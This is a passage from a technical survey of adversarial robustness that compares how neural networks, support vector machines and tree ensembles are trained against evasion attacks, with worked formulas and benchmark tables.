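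Making the network bigger neither caused nor solved the problem. Doubling the width of the larger network lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite problem in networks with too little capacity, which learned to give every image the same label.

### Examples a network can only memorise

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace much of robust overfitting to a minority of the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images didn't change.

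An attack makes hard examples harder, as in a linear classifier with a sigmoid output. There, the strength of the correction from a training example depends on $1-\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $d$ is the distance from the boundary on the correct side. An attack with a budget of 1 reduces $d$ by 1. For an easy example at distance 3, $1-\sigma(d)$ rises from 0.05 to 0.12. For a hard example at distance 1, it rises from 0.27 to 0.50, more than three times as large an increase.

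The timing alone doesn't prove that the hard images caused the damage, but Lee and colleagues also found that leaving those images out of training improved robustness. Yang and colleagues did something similar to forests with adversarial pruning, although pruning chooses which points to remove by their distance from the other class instead of by their training record.

Lee and colleagues prefer to soften the labels because it is difficult to decide how many images to remove. A network might train towards 90% "cat" instead of 100%, with more softening for harder images. This lets it still learn from a hard image without having to fit the label exactly.

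*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 gets worse as the budget grows, and is much milder at 2/255 than at 8/255. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern, and in their experiments the worse overfitting came with more memorisation of hard images. Besides memorisation, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names a second factor, a sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply.

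One remedy for this is weight averaging, which replaces the network's latest weights with a running average of recent ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, averaged the weights over roughly the last 200 updates. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes weight averaging and early stopping as partial remedies.

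### Generated images and the current record

Extra data seems to help more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes images from diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures, as arguably the most effective remedy so far. Its comparison includes these CIFAR-10 networks, all trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255. Scores are the percentage of test images classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

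| Network | Generated images | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 70.25 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.00 |

The networks with more images also trained for longer, and some were larger, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole rise. The result fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples. But the diffusion model was trained on no additional real photographs, so the gain came from better use of the existing ones.

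With enough generated images, early stopping may become unnecessary. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues kept the last version of each network. Training the transformer in the table's last row three times as long raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%, whereas robust overfitting would have lowered it. A larger transformer trained even longer reached 74.97%.

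They also varied the share of generated images in the training mix. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% with 90% generated ones. Neither run had early stopping, so robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the 17-point gap. Both runs used weight averaging, so it can't have been enough by itself to prevent the overfitting.

The record on this benchmark is only slightly higher, at 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) raised it from 73.71% by modifying a network after adversarial training so that small variations in its internal features had less effect. In July 2026, the modified network was still the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared at the same L-infinity budget. The 98 networks averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. The modified network classified 93.6% of unaltered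 images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change an image enough to make its original label wrong, which also accounts for some of the networks' remaining error.

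None of this ranks networks against trees, because these scores come from photographs and most results for trees come from tables.

### Other norms and unfamiliar inputs

The table's last column shows the same networks' accuracy under a norm they hadn't trained on. Much of the protection seems to carry over, since they still classify 62% to 72% of the images correctly. But when Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer on L2 changes, it scored 86.06% at the same L2 budget. The difference in size makes the comparison uneven, though the 14-point gap is much larger than the gains they got from size alone.

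The L-infinity and L2 budgets allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Moving them all by 8/255, the L-infinity budget, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, well beyond the L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 attacker can stay within that budget by moving 25 values by 0.1 each, over three times what the L-infinity budget allows. Training under one norm therefore leaves out some changes that count as small under the other.

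Improvement under one norm doesn't guarantee improvement under another. Between the third and fourth rows of the table, L-infinity accuracy rises by more than three points while L2 accuracy falls slightly. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models under several norms because a score for one norm can hide worse failures under others.

Even so, these networks did better than Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened trees, which L0 training made less robust under the other norms. The two cases involve different norms, so this doesn't show that robustness always transfers better in networks.

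Adversarially trained networks are also easier to attack on inputs unlike their training data. In *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications*, Chen (2021) used the network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its nearest training images. Attacks succeeded more often on the images farther away.

Chen turned this into a "blind-spot attack", which changes the contrast and brightness of an image before searching for a small adversarial change. For example, multiplying every pixel by 0.8 and adding 0.1 changes black from 0 to 0.1 and white from 1 to 0.9. A digit remains readable, but few training images have such values. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, small changes then fooled networks that had resisted attacks on the original images.

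The usual budget doesn't cover all of the initial shift, so the attack doesn't contradict those networks' scores, but it does show how narrowly the scores apply. The same attack should work on robust trees whose thresholds lie just out of reach of black and white pixels. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can't cross a threshold at 0.35, but a pixel that starts at 0.1 can.

### A malware network trained like a forest

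An early experiment gave neural networks roughly the same training that most retrained forests get. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units to recognise malicious Android apps from about 545,000 yes-or-no features. To keep the app working, the attacker could only add features, and only in the file that declares the app's components and permissions.

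The researchers attacked each finished network once, mixed 20, 100 or 250 of the resulting malware samples with harmless apps, and trained the network on the mix for one more pass. Then they crafted new attacks against the retrained network. For a network whose original training batches were 30% malware, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67% with 100 added samples but rose to 79% with 250. When the original batches were half malware, only adding 250 samples lowered the rate, from 69% to 68%.

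Grosse and colleagues conclude that too many samples can reduce resistance. They suggest that the network trained on half malware had fitted its malware samples very closely and needed more new ones to generalise. The experiment doesn't test this, and changes of a few points could come from randomness in training. The extra pass also contained no unaltered malware, so the network may have lost some of what it had learned.

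Distillation, the defence that Apruzzese and colleagues later used on forests, did better in the same study. It cut the attacks' success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the distilled network missed more unaltered malware. That figure is probably too favourable, since later attacks broke distillation in other networks.

Grosse and colleagues recognised that a single round of adversarial training was not ideal and recommended attacking and retraining repeatedly. Although their networks had a gradient and a continuous output, they did not become robust when the added examples were few and soon out of date.

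### Differences of kind and of degree

Neural networks differ in kind from tree ensembles in two ways. A network has a useful gradient with respect to its input, so a fairly strong attack takes little enough computation to run at every training step. Its output is also continuous and depends on weights that training can keep adjusting. A standard tree's output changes in jumps, and its early splits stay fixed until the software regrows the tree.

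Networks and tree ensembles differ in degree in how often their training renews the adversarial examples. The 200-pass CIFAR-10 run makes about 78,000 updates, each with new examples, while adversarial boosting of the digit model made 1,000 rounds and most forest studies make one. Tree ensembles can also use early stopping, as Andriushchenko and Hein did when they used held-back data to decide how many boosting rounds to keep.

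Neural networks can overfit too, both to the attack and to the training inputs. On CIFAR-10, overfitting to the inputs lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points, but the network still classified nearly half of the attacked images correctly at the end of the run. So even if a retrained forest overfits, that alone would not explain why it stays fragile.

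## Support vector machines and the penalty that robustness adds

PGD training gives a neural network new adversarial examples at every step, but the network still learns only from the ones the search finds. A linear support vector machine (SVM) avoids this problem because a short formula gives its worst loss within the attacker's budget. Training therefore needs no adversarial examples, so the SVM can't memorise them.

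### Margin and hinge loss

A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b .$$

The sign of the score $f(x)$ gives the class. With two features, the boundary is the straight line where the score is 0. The lines where the score is +1 and −1 run parallel to the boundary, each at an L2 distance of $1/\|w\|_2$, called the margin. If the weights are (3, 4), their L2 norm is 5 and the margin is 0.2.

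Training uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$. A correctly classified point beyond the margin has a loss of 0. One inside the margin with $yf(x)=0.4$ has a loss of 0.6, and a misclassified point with $yf(x)=-0.5$ has a loss of 1.5. Training also penalises large weights, which favours a wide margin even if a few points end up inside it.

### The worst loss within a budget

Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ to an input. The score for the correct class becomes

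$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)+y\,w\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker controls only the last term. The hinge loss never falls when the score for the correct class drops, so the best attack makes $y\,w\cdot\delta$ as negative as possible. Its lowest value is $-\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest value that $w\cdot\delta$ can take for a change of size 1. The worst hinge loss is therefore

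$$\max\big(0,\;1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The penalty depends on the attacker's norm. With weights of (3, 4), a budget of 0.1 and a point of class +1:

- Under L-infinity, the attacker lowers both features by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 7.
- Under L2, the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, by −0.06 and −0.08. This lowers the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The dual norm is the length of the weights, 5.
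- Under L1, the attacker spends the whole budget on the second feature and lowers the score by 0.4. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 4.

A point with a score of 1.2 has no hinge loss before the attack. An L-infinity attack can raise its loss to at most 0.5, and an L2 attack to at most 0.3, but the SVM still classifies it correctly in both cases.

Weights of (5, 0) would give the same L2 penalty of 0.5, but their L-infinity penalty would be 0.5 instead of 0.7, and their L1 penalty would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. So even with an exact formula, training against one norm doesn't give the best protection against another.

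Because the formula covers every change within the budget, a linear SVM can't overfit to the attack as long as the test uses the same norm and budget. The gap $D-B$ between error rates is therefore zero. The gap $E-D$ can remain, because the SVM may still fit peculiarities of its training inputs.

Retraining on sampled attacks can also work well for a linear SVM, as it did on the spam data of Li and colleagues. They point out that when the score is linear, their attacker's problem is convex and has a single best solution, so a search can find it reliably. However, an attack on an SVM should follow the score rather than the hinge loss, because the hinge loss is flat beyond the margin.

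The formula also gives a sensible result when classes are too close together. Suppose a class A point lies at 0.40 on a single feature, a class B point lies at 0.46, and the budget is 0.05. With a weight of $w$, the two worst-case losses add up to at least $2-0.06w+0.10|w|$. This is lowest at $w=0$, so the SVM gives every input the same answer, whereas a fully grown tree would separate the points. With a budget of 0.02, a weight of 100 and a threshold at 0.43 bring both worst-case losses to 0.

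### One budget for all points, or one for each

The penalty in this formula looks much like the penalty on large weights in ordinary SVM training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two coincide under certain conditions. The attacker must have one total budget $c$ to share among all the training points, so that $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. The training data must also be non-separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one point wrong. For every choice of $w$ and $b$, it then holds that

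$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)=c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big).$$

The right side is the training objective of a regularised SVM. The standard version squares the norm of the weights but has the same solutions with a different coefficient.

The proof relies on the misclassified point, whose hinge loss is already positive, so any further drop in its score adds the same amount to the loss. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that point adds exactly $c\|w\|_*$. Splitting the budget among points can't add more, because each share adds at most its size times $\|w\|_*$.

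An evasion attacker instead has a separate budget for each input, so the penalty belongs inside every hinge loss, as in the derivation above. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), the norm is L2, and four training points have correct-class scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2. Their hinge losses add up to 1.7. An attacker with a shared budget of 0.1 can raise the total to 2.2. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 for each point can raise it to 3.0, adding 0.3 at the second point and 0.5 at each of the last two.

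The difference grows with the amount of training data. A budget of 0.1 shared among 10,000 training points allows an average change of only 0.00001 per point. An ordinary regularised SVM may therefore have very little protection against evasion. For example, the undefended linear SVM in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* did poorly on digits even at a small budget.

A much larger penalty would help. For $m$ training points, setting $c=m\epsilon$ gives an upper bound on the loss against an attacker with a separate budget for each point. Xu and colleagues call penalties of this size overly conservative because they allow for the worst change at every point at once. The objection is fair if the changes are random noise, but an evasion attacker can alter every malicious input.

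Xu and colleagues also connect robustness to ordinary overfitting by treating the test data as a slightly disturbed copy of the training data. With enough data, nearly every test point has a training point of the same class close by, and the penalty accounts for the difference between them. They use this to prove that, for a broad class of SVMs, the error on new data approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows.

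So for an SVM, preparing for an attacker also limits overfitting. Adversarial retraining of trees adds points to the data but no such penalty.

### What carries over to kernels

Many tasks need a curved boundary, which a kernel SVM gets from an input's similarity to the training points:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,\qquad k(x,x_i)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $k$ is the Gaussian, or RBF, kernel and $\sigma$ is its width. If training changes the coefficient $\alpha_i$ of one training point, the scores of nearby inputs change too, by an amount that fades gradually with distance instead of stopping at an edge. At a distance of 0.1, the change is 99.5% as large as at the point itself when the width is 1, and 61% as large when the width is 0.1.

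A kernel SVM is still a linear classifier, but in a feature space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The exact formula would still apply if an attacker could move an input's position in that space directly, but real attackers change the original input and can reach only a curved set of positions in the feature space. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, explain that finding the worst change to the input is generally intractable. Their method solves the feature-space problem exactly, which gives an upper limit on the loss from changes to the input. They do this for the squared loss, but the same step works for the hinge loss.

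For the Gaussian kernel, a change of L2 size $\epsilon$ moves an input through the feature space by at most

$$\epsilon'=\sqrt{2-2\exp\!\big(-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

At a budget of 0.1, this distance is 0.10 for a width of 1 and 0.89 for a width of 0.1. If the weight vector in the feature space has length 5, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.5 at the larger width and 4.4 at the smaller. A tree ensemble has no such limit because its score jumps at thresholds.

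Experiments don't consistently support the resulting prediction that wide, smooth kernels should be more robust. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernels of different smoothness on four image datasets. The smoother kernels were less robust on three of them, and the fourth showed no clear pattern. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training point, was generally more robust when it was narrower. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect of width varied by dataset.

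There are two plausible reasons for this. First, a wide kernel may need much larger weights to separate classes that are close together, which would cancel the benefit of the smaller $\epsilon'$. Second, the limit concerns how far the score can move, but the predicted class depends only on the score's sign. A very narrow kernel behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be robust when the classes are well separated.

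### Hardened kernel SVMs

In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, Wu, Hu and Gu (2021) put the feature-space penalty inside the hinge loss and trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs with that loss. One task was to distinguish automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10 photographs. The FGSM and PGD attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the C&W attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50%.

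| Model | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | ZOO | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel SVM | 75.65 | 65.10 | 63.32 | 52.76 | 47.30 |
| Hardened linear SVM | 73.65 | 70.00 | 60.39 | 50.00 | 48.82 |
| Hardened kernel SVM | 75.22 | 74.65 | 66.37 | 54.90 | 51.76 |

Hardening the kernel SVM added nearly ten points of accuracy under FGSM but only three under PGD. Under C&W, the hardened model did about as well as guessing. Memorising adversarial examples can't explain this, because the model wasn't trained on any.

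Part of the reason may be that the Gaussian kernel measures L2 distance, while the FGSM and PGD attacks were limited in L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10, these attacks can change an image by an L2 distance of up to about 1.74, so the penalty fully covers them only if its budget is at least that large.

The ZOO attack, which often fails against tree ensembles, reduced the ordinary kernel SVM's accuracy nearly to chance. The SVM's smooth output lets corrections carry over to nearby inputs, but an attacker can also use it to work out which direction to change an input.

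On an easier task, telling handwritten 0s from 4s, hardening raised accuracy under the C&W attack from 89.42% to 95.46% and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images. Hardening also added little training time on the photographs, where Wu and colleagues trained the ordinary kernel SVM in 18.0 minutes and the hardened one in 18.7.

Yadav and colleagues hardened kernel logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM that replaces the hinge loss with a smooth one. For two classes, their method adds $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ to the loss at each training point. In a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so this is the same penalty as in the L-infinity formula. When the score is curved, the gradient describes it only near the training point, so the approximation is reliable only for small $\epsilon$.

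The hardened model was harder to fool than any other model tested, including adversarially trained networks, on images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. But it was the least accurate on unaltered clothing images. Training it on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary version.

### Undefended kernel SVMs in 2026

Yadav and colleagues also tested SVMs without hardening. The table compares the SVMs' accuracy under PGD, in percent, with that of two ordinarily trained neural networks on the ten-class clothing images.

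| Model | Unaltered | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian SVM | 90.01 | 69.11 | 34.76 | 4.50 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.62 | 50.67 | 8.29 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 90.54 | 26.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.57 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The SVMs lost accuracy much more slowly than the networks, but they also failed when the attack budget was large enough. Their accuracy depended on the choice of attack too. At 40/255, an attack that only estimated gradients left the Laplacian SVM with 40.51% accuracy instead of 4.50%.

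Undefended kernel logistic regression sometimes beat adversarially trained networks. On the Japanese characters, the Gaussian version kept 73.4% accuracy under changes of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. However, the LeNet had trained on changes of only 16/255, less than half the size of those in the test.

The advantage was less consistent on tabular data, where tree ensembles are most common. On census data, the largest attack cut a neural network's accuracy from 84.3% to 60.0% and that of kernel ridge regression, another kernel model, from 72.4% to 40.0%. On phishing data, the network was also more accurate at two of the three attack budgets. Yadav and colleagues leave a comparison with boosted trees to future work. That leaves few comparisons of SVMs and tree ensembles on the same data. Two are the 2016 digits benchmark, where an RBF SVM looked hardest to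 fool, and the Flash malware experiment, where retraining helped the SVM as little as it helped the forest.

### Trees, networks and SVMs compared

The table compares the three types of model when training takes an attacker into account. For trees, it describes retraining on adversarial examples.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks | SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How training finds the worst case | A search across boxes, usually approximate because an exact one can take minutes per input | Repeated gradient steps, which usually find a damaging change but may miss the worst | Linear: an exact formula. Kernel: an upper limit or a local approximation |
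| How a correction spreads to nearby inputs | Equally to every input in the same leaf, stopping at the leaf's edge | Continuously, over a distance that depends on the network and the training attack | Linear: across the whole input space. Kernel: fading with distance at a rate set by the width |
| What limits capacity | Depth, leaf size and the number of boosting rounds | Network size, early stopping and weight averaging | The penalty on the weights and, for kernels, the width |
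| How it fails | Thresholds stay close to the data, or a fresh attack finds another weak box | It learns one weak attack, or robust error rises on held-out inputs late in training | Linear: the boundary is too simple, or a large budget forces a constant answer. Kernel: the penalty is too loose or covers the wrong norm, and strong attacks still succeed |

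## Trees grown for the worst case

A linear SVM can train on a formula for its worst-case loss, without a list of adversarial examples. No formula that simple exists for a whole tree ensemble, but there is a close equivalent for a single threshold. A threshold tests one feature, so an attacker can move a point across it only if the point's value for that feature is within the attack budget of the threshold. Training can let the attacker put each such point on either side, then score the resulting split. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* presented the first general method of this kind in 2019.

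A robust split is one with the best score after such an attack. Choosing it requires no extra rows in the training data, and its score accounts for every change within the budget at that threshold.

### Two scores for six points

Suppose a node holds these six training points and the L-infinity budget is 0.1.

| Point | Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| b | A | 0.42 | 0.15 |
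| c | A | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| d | B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| e | B | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| f | B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.50 on feature 1 separates the classes perfectly, so its average Gini impurity is 0. The best threshold on feature 2, 0.425, puts a and b on the left and one A with three Bs on the right, for an average impurity of 4/6 × 0.375 = 0.25. Ordinary training therefore picks feature 1.

Under attack, feature 2 becomes the better split. Points b, c, d and e all lie within 0.1 of the threshold on feature 1. If the attacker moves b and c to the right and d to the left, each side holds equal numbers of As and Bs, and the impurity is 0.5, as high as with no split. Other thresholds on feature 1 do somewhat better, but none has a robust score below 0.40. On feature 2, the attacker can't move any point across the threshold, so the score stays at 0.25 and robust training picks that feature.

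The tree that splits on feature 1 makes no errors on the unaltered points and four under attack. The tree that splits on feature 2 misclassifies only c, with or without the attack. No classifier could do better under attack, because c and d have different labels and are only 0.10 apart.

### Finding the worst arrangement

Four movable points have 16 possible arrangements, and 40 have about a trillion. Gini impurity depends only on how many points of each class end up on each side, which shortens the search a great deal. The arrangement is worst when the left side receives the same share of class A as of class B, because the split then reveals nothing about the class:

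$$\frac{L_A+y}{N_A}=\frac{L_B+x}{N_B}.$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the total numbers of points of each class at the node, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers that stay on the left whatever the attacker does. The attacker places $y$ movable A points and $x$ movable B points on the left. For feature 1, the equation is $(1+y)/3 = x/3$, and $y=0$, $x=1$ is the arrangement just described.

For single trees and forests, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* finds an approximate solution by going through the movable points. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, solve the equation directly. Their algorithm, GROOT, takes the solution closest to the points' original arrangement and rounds it to whole points. This takes the same short time no matter how many points can move, but the rounding can miss the exact worst case.

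GROOT also tries more thresholds than ordinary training does. For a point at 3.3 and a budget of 0.2, it tests 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the point across thresholds between 3.1 and 3.5. After choosing a split, it divides the points that could cross it between the two branches in the same numbers as the attack would. Users can set a separate limit for each feature, allow changes in one direction only, or let only malicious points move.

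Boosted trees make the search harder because their split score depends on each point's gradient as well as its class, so counting points is not enough. The 2019 method checks four arrangements and keeps the worst score: every point where it is, all movable points on the left, all on the right, and all swapped to the opposite side. With Gini impurity on feature 1 above, the four scores are 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.44, so the method misses the true worst case of 0.50. It still picks feature 2 here, but it is not guaranteed to choose correctly in general.

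Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on fourteen small and medium-sized datasets, with a budget of 0.1. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy under an exact attack was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% with the four-arrangement shortcut and 76.9% with GROOT. On spam detection, accuracy under attack was 34.0% for ordinary trees and 87.4% for GROOT. On sonar readings, with 60 features and only 208 examples, GROOT raised it from 4.9% to 43.2%, which is worse than guessing.

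### When a later split changes the attack

Growing a tree one split at a time creates another problem, because each new split changes the leaf values and may therefore change which attack is worst. Calzavara and colleagues designed the Treant algorithm to prevent this.

At each threshold, Treant sorts the points into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the two leaf values $a$ and $b$ that minimise

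$$\sum_{\text{left}}\ell(a,y_i)+\sum_{\text{right}}\ell(b,y_i)+\sum_{\text{either}}\max\{\ell(a,y_i),\,\ell(b,y_i)\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one point. Every movable point contributes the larger of its two possible losses, so there is no need to list arrangements. If $\ell$ is convex, the whole sum is too, and a numerical solver can find the best $a$ and $b$.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven points labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, under squared loss. A threshold puts the first three on the left, and the attacker can move only the third. Ordinary training assigns the leaves −1 and 2, for a total loss of 2 without an attack and 5 when the third point moves right. Treant's formula assigns −1.5 and 1.6, which lowers the loss under attack to 3.7. The worst attack still moves the third point right, so training continues with that point in the right leaf.

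Suppose the next split divides the right leaf on a feature the attacker can't change, putting the third point and one of the 2s together. Their natural leaf value is 1, and the other three points get a value of 2. The third point would now have a loss of 1 on the right, compared with 2.25 on the left, so the attacker leaves it on the left. The total loss rises to 3.75, which makes the tree worse than it was before the extra split.

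To rule this out, Treant requires the third point's loss on the right to stay at least as high as its loss on the left. The new leaf then gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the total loss under attack falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance. It keeps the assumptions behind the early splits true as the tree grows, but it excludes some leaf values that would fit the data better.

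### Adding up each tree's worst case

Treant's guarantee holds for one tree at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein wanted one for the summed score of a boosted ensemble, $F(x)=\sum_t f_t(x)$. An input is safe if $yF(x+\delta)$ stays positive for every change $\delta$ within the budget. Their bound is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_t y f_t(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_t\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y f_t(x+\delta)=\tilde G(x,y).$$

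On the left side, the attacker must choose one change for all the trees, while the right side uses the worst change for each tree separately. No single change can do more harm than all of those together, so the input is provably safe if $\tilde G$ is positive. $\tilde G$ is easy to calculate because it only requires checking, for each tree, the leaves that the input can reach within the budget.

If $\tilde G$ is negative, the input may still be safe. For example, suppose an input of class +1 has a value of 0.50 on some feature, and the attacker can change that value by up to 0.1. One stump, a tree with a single threshold, outputs −1 below 0.45 and +2 above it, and another outputs +2 below 0.55 and −1 above it. Each stump's worst output is −1, so $\tilde G$ is −2. But the attacker can't put the feature below 0.45 and above 0.55 at the same time. The true worst score is −1 + 2 = 1, so the input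 is safe.

For stumps, grouping by feature removes this error. If $F_k$ is the sum of all the stumps that test feature $k$, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} yF(x+\delta)=\sum_k\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon} yF_k(x_k+\delta_k).$$

This is exact because an L-infinity budget lets the attacker choose the change to each feature independently. Within a group, the score is constant between thresholds, so sorting the thresholds and checking each interval finds the minimum. A deeper tree tests several features, so it doesn't belong to a single group. The change to feature 1 that does the most harm in one tree may not help the attacker in another, so the problem no longer splits into independent parts, and only the bound is still quick to compute.

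The bound was tight for ensembles trained on it. With trees of depth 4, it exceeded the exact robust test error by at most half a percentage point on eight two-class datasets. For normally trained trees that told the digit 2 from 6, the bound was 100%, while the exact robust error was 89.6%.

Training weights each point by $\exp(-\tilde G(x,y))$ instead of the ordinary $\exp(-yF(x))$, so the points most exposed to attack count most. The algorithm then searches for the split and leaf values that minimize the new tree's worst-case loss.

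A split in one branch can still affect points that an attacker could move in from another branch. The algorithm therefore prunes each tree after growing it, until the tree lowers the bound on the total training loss. Adversarial boosting, which trains only on the examples its attack found, doesn't guarantee that each new tree will lower this bound.

### Robust boosting against adversarial training

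Andriushchenko and Hein compared their method, robust boosting, with adversarially trained boosted trees at three depths. Each cell shows the exact robust test error in percent for adversarial training, then for robust boosting.

| Dataset (L-infinity budget) | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 29.2 → 10.2 | 27.0 → 6.6 | 19.7 → 8.8 |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 38.3 → 36.4 | 46.8 → 35.7 | 77.9 → 35.7 |
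| RNA sequences (0.025) | 22.9 → 21.6 | 24.8 → 21.3 | 30.8 → 21.1 |
| Digits 1 and 5 (0.3) | 8.8 → 1.8 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 10.5 → 1.2 |
| Digits 2 and 6 (0.3) | 17.5 → 4.8 | 15.1 → 3.8 | 11.7 → 3.0 |
| Sandals and sneakers (0.1) | 13.5 → 8.6 | 14.1 → 8.0 | 16.5 → 8.3 |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks (8/255) | 19.0 → 7.8 | 8.4 → 4.7 | 13.3 → 10.6 |
| Signs: 30 and 70 limits (8/255) | 28.8 → 23.4 | 26.7 → 20.9 | 25.5 → 21.1 |

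Robust boosting did better in all 24 comparisons. The gap was small on the RNA data with shallow trees and very large on the digit data. On the diabetes data, adversarial training failed badly at depth 8, but robust trees did as well at depth 8 as at depth 4.

The ensembles in each pair have the same kind of boxes, the same sudden jumps at thresholds and the same maximum depth, but they were trained differently. This is strong evidence, at least on these datasets, that trees as such are not the obstacle. It doesn't prove that adversarial training must fail on trees, because the training attack was a random search of only ten steps, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

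The four-arrangement shortcut from 2019 did less well. With trees of depth 4, it beat adversarial training on six of the eight datasets but did worse on both pairs of road signs. On the first pair, its robust error was 9.7%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary boosting. A method that accounts for the attacker at every split can still produce a fragile ensemble if it estimates the attack poorly.

Andriushchenko and Hein also tested robust boosting on standard ten-class image sets, using one ensemble for each class. They compared it with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, that had proofs of robustness. The table gives, in percent, the exact errors for the trees and proven upper limits on the errors for the networks.

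| Images and budget | Trees: ordinary error | Trees: robust error | Best network in the comparison: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Clothing (FMNIST), 0.1 | 14.2 | 23.2 | 30.7 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 8/255 | 58.5 | 74.7 | 68.0 |

In 2019 this made the trees competitive with provably robust networks, and on clothing they were the best of the models compared. But the networks' error figures are upper limits, so their true errors may be lower. The trees struggled with the photographs, getting more than half of the unaltered ones wrong, as expected of a model that tests one colour value at a time. The best adversarially trained networks now do far better on these photographs, though without proofs of robustness.

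### Robust splits in random forests

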